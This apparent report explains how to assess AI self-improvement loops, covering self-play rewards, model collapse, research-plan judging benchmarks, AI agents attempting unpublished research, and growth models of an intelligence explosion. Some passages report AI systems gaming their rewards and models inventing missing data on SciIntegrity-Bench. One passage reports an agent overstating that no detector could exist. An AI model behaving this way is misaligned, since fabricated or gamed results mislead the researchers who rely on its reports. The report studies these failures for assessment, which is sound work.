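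In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed the outside program as well. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver is least certain. If p is the share of the Solver's attempts that give its most common answer, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when they all do. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out, this formula relies on the Solver's most common answer, not one from an independent source. If the Solver makes the same mistake every time, the reward is 0, just as it is for a problem the Solver has mastered.

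Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero still improved a model with 4 billion weights by 6.49 points on maths benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. A model with 8 billion weights gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds. An assessor should therefore not dismiss a loop merely because its signal ranks low.

Scores depend on how the answers are marked. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) used mathematical software, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recheck answers, and got different absolute scores. It also rewarded the Challenger for problems on which several solvers disagreed, including one from a different model family. After one more round, this raised the average score on three sets of competition maths problems about 1.3 points above R-Zero's. The gain is small, but it suggests that including a different model among the solvers can help.

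Longer runs of self-play often go wrong. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the filter that decides which self-written tasks enter training from the reward for solving them. With a strict filter, training stayed stable under every reward tested, even one that only measured whether the solver agreed with itself. Without the filter, none of those rewards kept it stable. An assessor should therefore check how a system filters its training tasks as well as how it rewards answers.

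### How a failing loop shows itself

When a judge shares the errors of the model it judges, a self-improvement loop can reinforce those errors. Chen and colleagues discuss work by Tan and colleagues, who found that rewards tied to confidence give too much credit to high-confidence mistakes. Training then reinforces the errors the model is least likely to detect. A sign of this problem is that the model's agreement with itself rises while its accuracy on independently marked questions stays flat or falls. Using another company's model as the judge helps only to the extent that its errors are different.

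Training on a model's own output can also reduce variety. Suppose one text in a thousand in the original data concerns a rare disease. If a model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none will concern the disease. A successor trained only on those texts learns nothing about the disease and cannot pass anything on. Over several generations, the rare cases disappear. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature*. Average scores can stay high for a while despite the loss, so an assessor should look at results on rare cases and at how similar the outputs have become.

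Adding real data counters model collapse. The computer scientist Hector Zenil argues that a system will degenerate if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues reply that any practical project can avoid this, but they say nobody has established the minimum outside information needed. Even a reliable signal doesn't guarantee stability. Chen and colleagues cite coding models that were trained on a genuine pass-or-fail test and improved, then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to a score near zero.

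Gaming the score means raising it without doing the task better. People usually discover this when the score keeps rising but a separate measure of the same ability does not. In self-play, the part that writes the problems can game its reward too, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long runs to this. Systems that write up research can similarly report success when they have failed. On SciIntegrity-Bench, which sets tasks where the only honest response is to admit failure, seven leading models failed the test 34.2% of the time. When data were missing, all seven invented data, though some disclosed it.

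A loop can sometimes catch a misleading score if it has another measure to compare the score with. A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that Chen and colleagues describe, ran the later training stages of a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks. It found that some changes set records on its internal metric without affecting an external one. From then on, it treated a high internal score as evidence against a change. People had supplied the external metric, and the system could not have detected the problem without it.

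The hardest failure to detect is doing well at a question that is no longer worth asking. A team might spend a year raising its system's score on a benchmark that no longer predicts anything useful. The evaluator could be accurate and the gains steady, so nothing the loop measures would show a fault. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in" and say that detecting it requires looking beyond the loop's own criteria. They cite one experiment in which records of earlier failures helped agents work faster on open-ended tasks but kept some capable agents from leaving the earlier approach. An assessor can check for this failure by asking who can change the project's goal and when they last did.

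### Judging a research plan before running it

Changing the goal is part of direction-setting, which has no good signal. A program can check that an experiment ran, but not whether it was worth running. Chen and colleagues divide direction-setting into two parts. The first is judging proposed directions, which researchers can test by comparing a model's judgments with an expert's. The second, coming up with directions and noticing when to abandon a question, is much harder to measure.

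In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a narrow part of the first, whether a model can tell if a planned experiment can test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and selected 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness, 641 rated high and 458 rated low. They used a model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, then asked 12 models to rate the plans.

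| Average over 12 models | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound plans approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound plans approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |

The strict instructions told models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. Models then approved fewer plans but were no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. Their accuracy, averaged equally over sound and unsound plans, was about 59% under the standard instructions and 58% under the strict ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model under each set of instructions reached about 70%. If an automated laboratory had 100 ideas, 10 of them sound, the average model would approve 9 sound plans and 67 unsound ones under the standard instructions, or 4 sound and 18 unsound under the strict ones.

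The original reviewers had seen complete papers, so the results may have influenced their ratings. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing results. Under the standard instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, and the study doesn't establish how accurate people are at the task. The models did detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Companies have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

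### Six days on an unpublished research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses a method it calls shadow evaluation to test whole research projects. An agent received the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. Authors from the original paper, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

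They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference. The first paper's question was whether researchers could break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second paper's task was to build a detector that would raise an alarm when a model for tables of data became less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for running experiments, and web access.

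The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also handled the engineering well, searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they lacked the judgement to test an idea properly before dropping it.

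The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no detector of the required type could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

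Neither agent appears to have gamed its score. Each could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. These reviews were useful because they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to redesign the experiments or start again, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

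Two rejections cannot establish how often agents fail, because an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both tests one time in four. The logs are more informative than the scores because they show similar mistakes in separate runs. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and most of the same problems appeared. This makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused all of them, though the new agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

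The study's design has other limits. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had taken much longer than six days, and no human team attempted the task under the same limits. The agents had to submit a paper even if they thought they had found nothing worth publishing. Several of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted that model's ability to do AI research.

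The study supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that, in mid-2026, two capable agents could do the engineering for these projects but did not produce good research from it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from raising well-defined scores, a laboratory could automate much of its work while people still choose the research directions.

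### Whether research judgement can be learned

Models may be able to learn research judgement from results. A model could train on a laboratory's records of what its staff expected from each experiment and what happened, and learn to predict which ideas will work. Ho and colleagues point to an attempt to teach models "scientific taste" from where papers were published and how often they were cited. Kirgis and colleagues think that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning.

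They don't claim to have found one. Both papers in their study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as one with good judgement. The strict instructions in SoundnessBench made some models do this. GPT-5.4 went from approving 74.6% of sound plans to approving none.

The results a model could learn from are also imperfect. Citations partly measure what is fashionable, and published papers over-represent experiments that worked. A laboratory's own records avoid some of this bias, but they usually contain no results for ideas that staff turned down. Small experiments produce results within hours, while a new research direction may take years to evaluate, so a model would probably learn to judge small technical choices long before it learned which questions to pursue. A laboratory could test for either ability by having a model rank proposals before anyone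 ran them, running some low-ranked proposals as well as the high-ranked ones, and comparing the model's predictions with those of the staff.

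## Estimate whether each gain makes the next one easier

A project that can recognise real improvements usually finds the easy ones first. Each improvement may make it better at research, but the remaining problems are harder. Progress speeds up if the project's ability grows faster than the difficulty, and slows if it grows more slowly, even though the project is still improving itself.

Yudkowsky introduces this contest with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists describe the reaction by its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Below 1 the reaction dies out, slightly above 1 it grows, and far above 1 it explodes. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium, and he gives an argument for each case.

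The argument for a factor below 1 is that, on many computing problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. A program that puts in 1,000 units of work might gain 3 units of ability (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000). If it reinvests those 3 units, its gain rises only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. The argument for a factor just above 1 is that people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and the world economy has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate. One argument for a factor far above 1 comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so large gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more effort. Another is that an AI might use its discoveries to enlarge or speed up its own mind, which people have never been able to do with their brains. Yudkowsky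 admits that he has greatly simplified the evolutionary history, and evolution is a poor guide to how hard it will be for engineers to make the next improvement to a language model.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses a system's speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance rises by half, the system improves a third faster. The equation is true almost by definition, so it can't predict anything until someone specifies how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as the system improves.

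### A model of the contest

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a toy example of how a growing AI workforce and rising research difficulty can interact. At first, a fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. The workforce doubles every time, so progress speeds up whenever the number of papers needed less than doubles.

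Economists use a more general version, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the level of software. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the research effort going in at that moment.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
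- β (beta) measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If β is 0, the same effort always raises A by the same percentage. The larger β is, the more effort each doubling takes.
- k is a constant that sets the starting speed.

The returns parameter, r, is λ/β. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, k · A^(−β) · E^λ. If research effort doubles, E^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, and A can double λ/β times before the growth rate falls back to where it was. So r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson define r using cumulative effort, meaning all the research ever done in the field. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative and current effort double equally often, so the two definitions agree.

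If AI does all the research, so that E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the doublings take this long, in months:

| r | β | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
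|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 |

Software improves 16-fold over four doublings, which takes about 2.6 years in the top row and 6.6 years in the bottom one. The middle row is harder to recognise in practice, because its first two doublings take 12 months and 10.7 months, a difference that a good year of hiring could also produce.

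If the trend in the top row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. In the middle row, they would fit into about nine years. No physical system can double infinitely many times, so r must eventually fall, but the model can't predict when.

A loop with r below 1 can still bring rapid change if it starts quickly. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software is already doubling in a month when AI takes over all the research. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With r = 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The one-month start is only an illustration, but it shows why an assessor needs to estimate the starting speed as well as r.

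The acceleration also depends on λ. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months, so progress speeds up much more gradually than in the table. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to waste less effort than people do when many work at once, because copies of a program can share what they know.

### When people still do part of the work

In current projects, E does not grow in proportion to A, because people do much of the research and their number doesn't double when A does. One simple way to account for them is to give AI a weight s between 0 and 1 and people a weight of 1 − s, so that doubling A multiplies research effort by 2^s. The loop then speeds up only if s × r is greater than 1.

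With r = 2 again, λ = 1 and a fixed number of people, every doubling takes 12 months if AI's weight, s, is one half. If s is one quarter, successive doublings take 12, 14.3, 17 and 20.2 months. A laboratory's progress could therefore slow down even with r well above 1. As AI takes over more of the work, s rises, and progress could begin to accelerate even if r stays the same.

That calculation assumes that AI work can partly make up for a shortage of human work, which may not be true for some steps. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI does 95% of research tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%. But if every project needs some of that human work, research can go at most 20 times faster until AI can do some of the remaining tasks, however good it becomes at its own share.

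An upturn in a capability measure, such as METR's estimate of the length of task a model can complete, does not show that s × r has passed 1, because hiring can also speed up progress.

### What past research suggests about r

You can estimate r before research is fully automated. If software doubles every 9 months while research effort doubles every 12, each doubling of effort has produced 12/9 doublings of software, so r is about 1.3. Many of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which surveys ways to measure returns to research and tries them on computer chess, other software and US economic productivity.

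| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (computing power needed for training) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, which is the closest of these to present-day AI. Its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. With λ = 1, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last at the low end and a third less time at the high end. The computer vision data therefore favour acceleration but don't rule out a slowdown.

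The last row rests on the roughest evidence. Eth and Davidson divide 28%, a typical yearly improvement in algorithms, by 7%, the yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most of those programmers and graduates were not working on algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat the figure with particular caution.

They then adjust the estimates upwards for two reasons. Better training combines with later improvements such as scaffolds, which might double r. New abilities, which efficiency measurements partly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty in both directions. They support the first adjustment partly with an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after training were worth about as much each year as improvements to training itself. They offer no comparable measurement for the second. Without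 either adjustment, the estimate for computer vision is 1.4, close enough to 1 for errors in the data to matter.

The count of researchers is one likely source of error. For computer vision, the estimate uses the number of people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. If the average newcomer contributed less than the early researchers did, true effort grew more slowly than the count, and r is higher than estimated. Computing power also grew over the period, and if much of the progress came from running more experiments, r would be lower for a project with fixed hardware.

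The estimates also measure how much compute it takes to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Eth and Davidson think training and running efficiency improve at similar rates. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. This supports their view, but it covers only one field and a few years.

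The equation may be wrong because it assumes that every doubling of effort produces the same number of doublings in software. To support this assumption, Eth and Davidson cite transistors and solar panels, whose cost has fallen for decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They also cite economies, where research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially, at different rates. They concede that most of this evidence is indirect and that a mistake in this assumption could overturn their analysis.

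Past values of r may not hold for more advanced systems, because software must approach some limit as it improves. Eth and Davidson argue that the limit is probably far off. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If software could match the brain's efficiency, it could still improve about a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. The comparison favors the brain because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. It also doesn't show that r would stay above 1 up to the limit.

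### Following a gain round the loop

An assessor can also use the arrows drawn from one part of a project to the next as a test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives each arrow an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities round a loop gives the loop's strength. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.8% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.5%, the original improvement speeds up the search by 0.4%. If an improvement feeds back by several routes, their strengths add up.

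For a loop in which better algorithms make better models and better models help find algorithms, they reduce the test to three numbers:

1. the return to research, which is the r of the growth model
2. how much research effort rises with each gain in AI capability
3. how much capability rises with each gain in algorithms

If the product exceeds 1, the loop can accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power from outside. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

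Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the gain to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

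Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for that percentage, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey for Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview, staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling in algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by less than 50%, and the next doubling would take longer. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining.

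The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they say, because it comes from staff judging their own productivity. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the effect on research, which also depends on experiments. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The calculation also takes the productivity figure from one model and the index score from another.

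Estimates of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training the largest models, and another of tenfold a year for all stages combined. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply r values of 0.8 and 2.1. The table shows how the strength of the loop changes with both disputed figures, assuming the same 16-point rise in the index.

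| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Strength if AI raises research output 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, so the conclusion would hold even with fairly large errors in the inputs. But the table averages over the whole period, and the loop may have strengthened towards the end. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about twice the average, enough to pass the threshold even with r = 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

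Effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If software progress did not speed up to match, r has fallen. Estimates from 2024 can't show whether it has, since AI did little of the research then.

### Acceleration in only some skills

A loop that improves algorithms needs only the skills used to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad capabilities that raise output across the economy. Progress could accelerate in programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check, while models improve slowly at managing a business or judging a medical case. They admit that the division is too neat, since a narrow system might, for example, discover a way for models to learn from far fewer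 examples, which would help with almost everything.

Acceleration can also be uneven within AI research. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling that process's efficiency reduces the total to 75, and doubling it again reduces the total to 62.5, but no further improvement can bring it below 50. The system may look self-improving for several rounds and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. An assessor can anticipate this by estimating how much of the total computing power the improving process uses. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

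Some loops work through income. A better model earns more money, which its maker spends on chips, data and staff to help produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds the strength of these economic loops to that of the research loop, so a company could pass the threshold even if its research loop alone would not. They expect the economic loops to be slower. Much of the money also currently comes from investors, who could decide to stop investing.

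### The delay before a gain helps

The growth model assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. Burtsev takes the loop delay into account. His model also has a threshold at 1, which depends on a "reproduction number":

reproduction number = χ · a / σ

The reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is operational closure, the fraction of that increase actually achieved, and σ (sigma) is how much productivity falls because the remaining problems are harder. Suppose a gain could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that increase is achieved, and the harder problems lower productivity by 4%. The reproduction number is then 0.6 × 10/4, or 1.5, so the gain more than offsets the added difficulty. If AI does all the research and every increase is fully achieved, the reproduction number equals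 r.

The delay doesn't change whether a project's reproduction number is above or below 1, but it limits how fast the effect can build up. If one of two identical laboratories makes a small extra discovery, its lead grows when the reproduction number is above 1. However much staff or computing power that laboratory adds, the lead's growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the lead takes at least 1.7 months to double if the delay is one month, about 10 months if it is six months, and almost three and a half years if it is two years.

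The first nuclear reactor shows how much difference this makes. Its multiplication factor was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and that without them the factor would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

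An AI project's gains can similarly reach the improver by a fast route, such as scaffold edits, and a slow one, such as new training runs. If the project passes the threshold only when both routes are counted, it will accelerate at a pace closer to that of the slow route, and people will have some time to notice. They may not have that time if the fast route is enough by itself, so an assessor should estimate the fast route separately.

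Burtsev also models what happens when laboratories learn from one another. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Alone, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7, and its gains die away. Their combined number is 1.1, because an initial gain of 1 leads to a combined gain of 1.1, then 1.21, and so on. An assessor could miss this by studying one laboratory in isolation, or could make the reverse mistake of crediting a project with acceleration that depends on other people's discoveries.

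Feedback can speed up progress even when the reproduction number stays below 1. In one such simulation by Burtsev, the system reaches its highest capability target in 74 years, compared with 96 without feedback. In other simulations, the number rises above 1 for a while, then falls as the easier discoveries run out. He chose the main parameters to illustrate different patterns, and nobody has measured them, so these times are not forecasts.

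### Estimating r for a single project

To estimate r for one project, an assessor needs a measure of software that can keep doubling. The computing power or money needed to reach a fixed level of performance works better than a benchmark score, because a system that scores 60% cannot double its score. The assessor should record this amount for several versions of the system on the same tasks. If it halves, software has doubled. The tasks should include the research work that the loop depends on, because an ability measured on other tasks may have no effect on the next round.

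The assessor also needs to know how quickly effort is growing. For a laboratory, effort includes people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine these by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending, which is reasonable if the laboratory spends its money where it helps most. Here is an invented example:

| Input | Share of research spending | Doublings a year | Contribution |
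|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Computing power for experiments | 60% | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| Computing power for AI researchers | 10% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Total effort | 100% | | 1.82 |

If the laboratory's software doubles 1.6 times a year, r is 1.6/1.82, or about 0.9. If the assessor counted only people, r would appear to be 1.6, and the forecast would change from a slowdown to an acceleration. Outsiders can roughly estimate staff numbers and total computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, and few reliable figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024.

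Two growth rates give only the ratio λ/β. To learn how sharply progress would speed up or slow down, the assessor needs to estimate λ separately, using a case where effort changed suddenly. A laboratory might double one team's computing power, or give some teams early access to a new model, and compare their progress with that of similar teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised experiments of this kind. As a simpler substitute, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but would show whether the laboratory expects extra AI researchers to help without extra computing power.

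## Look for the input that will hold the loop back

An r above 1 means a fully automated loop would speed up if nothing else held the research back. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast such a loop could go. They average estimates from three fields of AI research and get an r of about 1.4. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, AI progress would be ten times faster than today.

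The calculation leaves out bottlenecks, the inputs that don't grow with the rest and so limit the whole loop. Research needs researchers, but also chips, time, data, money and people's approval. A shortage of any of these can slow a loop even when its returns look excellent.

### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

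speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster. Those 80 days become 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project can't become more than 5 times faster. If AI makes 95% of the work 10 times faster, the project goes 6.9 times faster, and the limit is 20.

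In the first case, the human work used to take 20% of the time and now takes 20 days out of 28, or 71%. Making the AI faster at the tasks it already does therefore helps little. If it were 100 times faster instead of 10 times, the project would still take 20.8 days. If the AI instead did half of the remaining human work, at the old tenfold speed, the project would take 19 days.

The last human tasks matter more as AI gets faster. If AI does each task 10 times faster, going from 95% to full automation raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 times to 10 times. If AI does each task 100 times faster, the same step raises the overall speed-up from 17 times to 100 times. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years, then a large jump as it automates the last tasks.

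*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a growth model in which better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. An assessor should look for the second effect separately, by asking which research tasks a project's newest model does that the previous one couldn't. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome hard-to-automate tasks, but they say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

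Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. If that were 26% of the working time, and Claude finished it instantly, research would go only 1.35 times faster, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real speed-up could be larger. To find the remaining human work in a project, an assessor can follow several improvements from idea to use, some from before the staff adopted a new model and some from after, and see which steps still take as many days.

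### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power

If AI took over all the human tasks, a laboratory would have more researchers than it could keep busy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes AI that matches human experts and costs no more to run than today's models.

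Those researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, because an AI experiment usually involves training a model, often a small one, to see whether a change helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing power for the final training of released models and 90% for experiments.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but a laboratory can change the mix. If research labour becomes cheap, the laboratory can put more labour into planning and run fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how far labour and computing power can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a laboratory would increase its computing power per researcher if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power and it wanted to produce the same research at the lowest cost. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes,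 and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much research the laboratory can do.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, works out that limit with a standard formula from economics:

research speed = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

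C is computing power and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of today's amount. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. So if C stays at 1, the speed can never pass (½)^(1/ρ).

| Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
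| 1.00 | 32 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy mostly fall between the first and fourth rows. One study of American manufacturing found 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, it would cap AI software progress at about six times today's speed.

The formula gives both inputs equal weight, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's spending on computing and staff. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, the limit in the third row falls from 32 to less than 8.

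Even at an elasticity of exactly 1, which sets no limit, a loop may not accelerate. Ho and Whitfill apply the same test as for a loop with a fixed number of people, multiplying r by the weight of the growing input. Here that input is labour, which accounts for about one third of research spending. After this multiplication, all their estimates of r fall below 1. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, which uses the same estimates, the first three doublings would take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, instead of 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6.

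### Why the published estimates conflict

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they got two opposite answers. When they treated computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes computing power a strong substitute for researchers. When they instead used the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

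The same purchases can support both answers because an experiment can get more expensive while computing power gets cheaper. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and the largest AI models need 100 times as many calculations. A full-sized experiment then costs ten times as much. If the company now spends a larger share of its budget on computing, in the first model this means it is switching to something cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. In the second, it means the company is paying more for something it can't do without.

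The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-sized experiments a company can run stays constant, so the second estimate in effect depends on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong". Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

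### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

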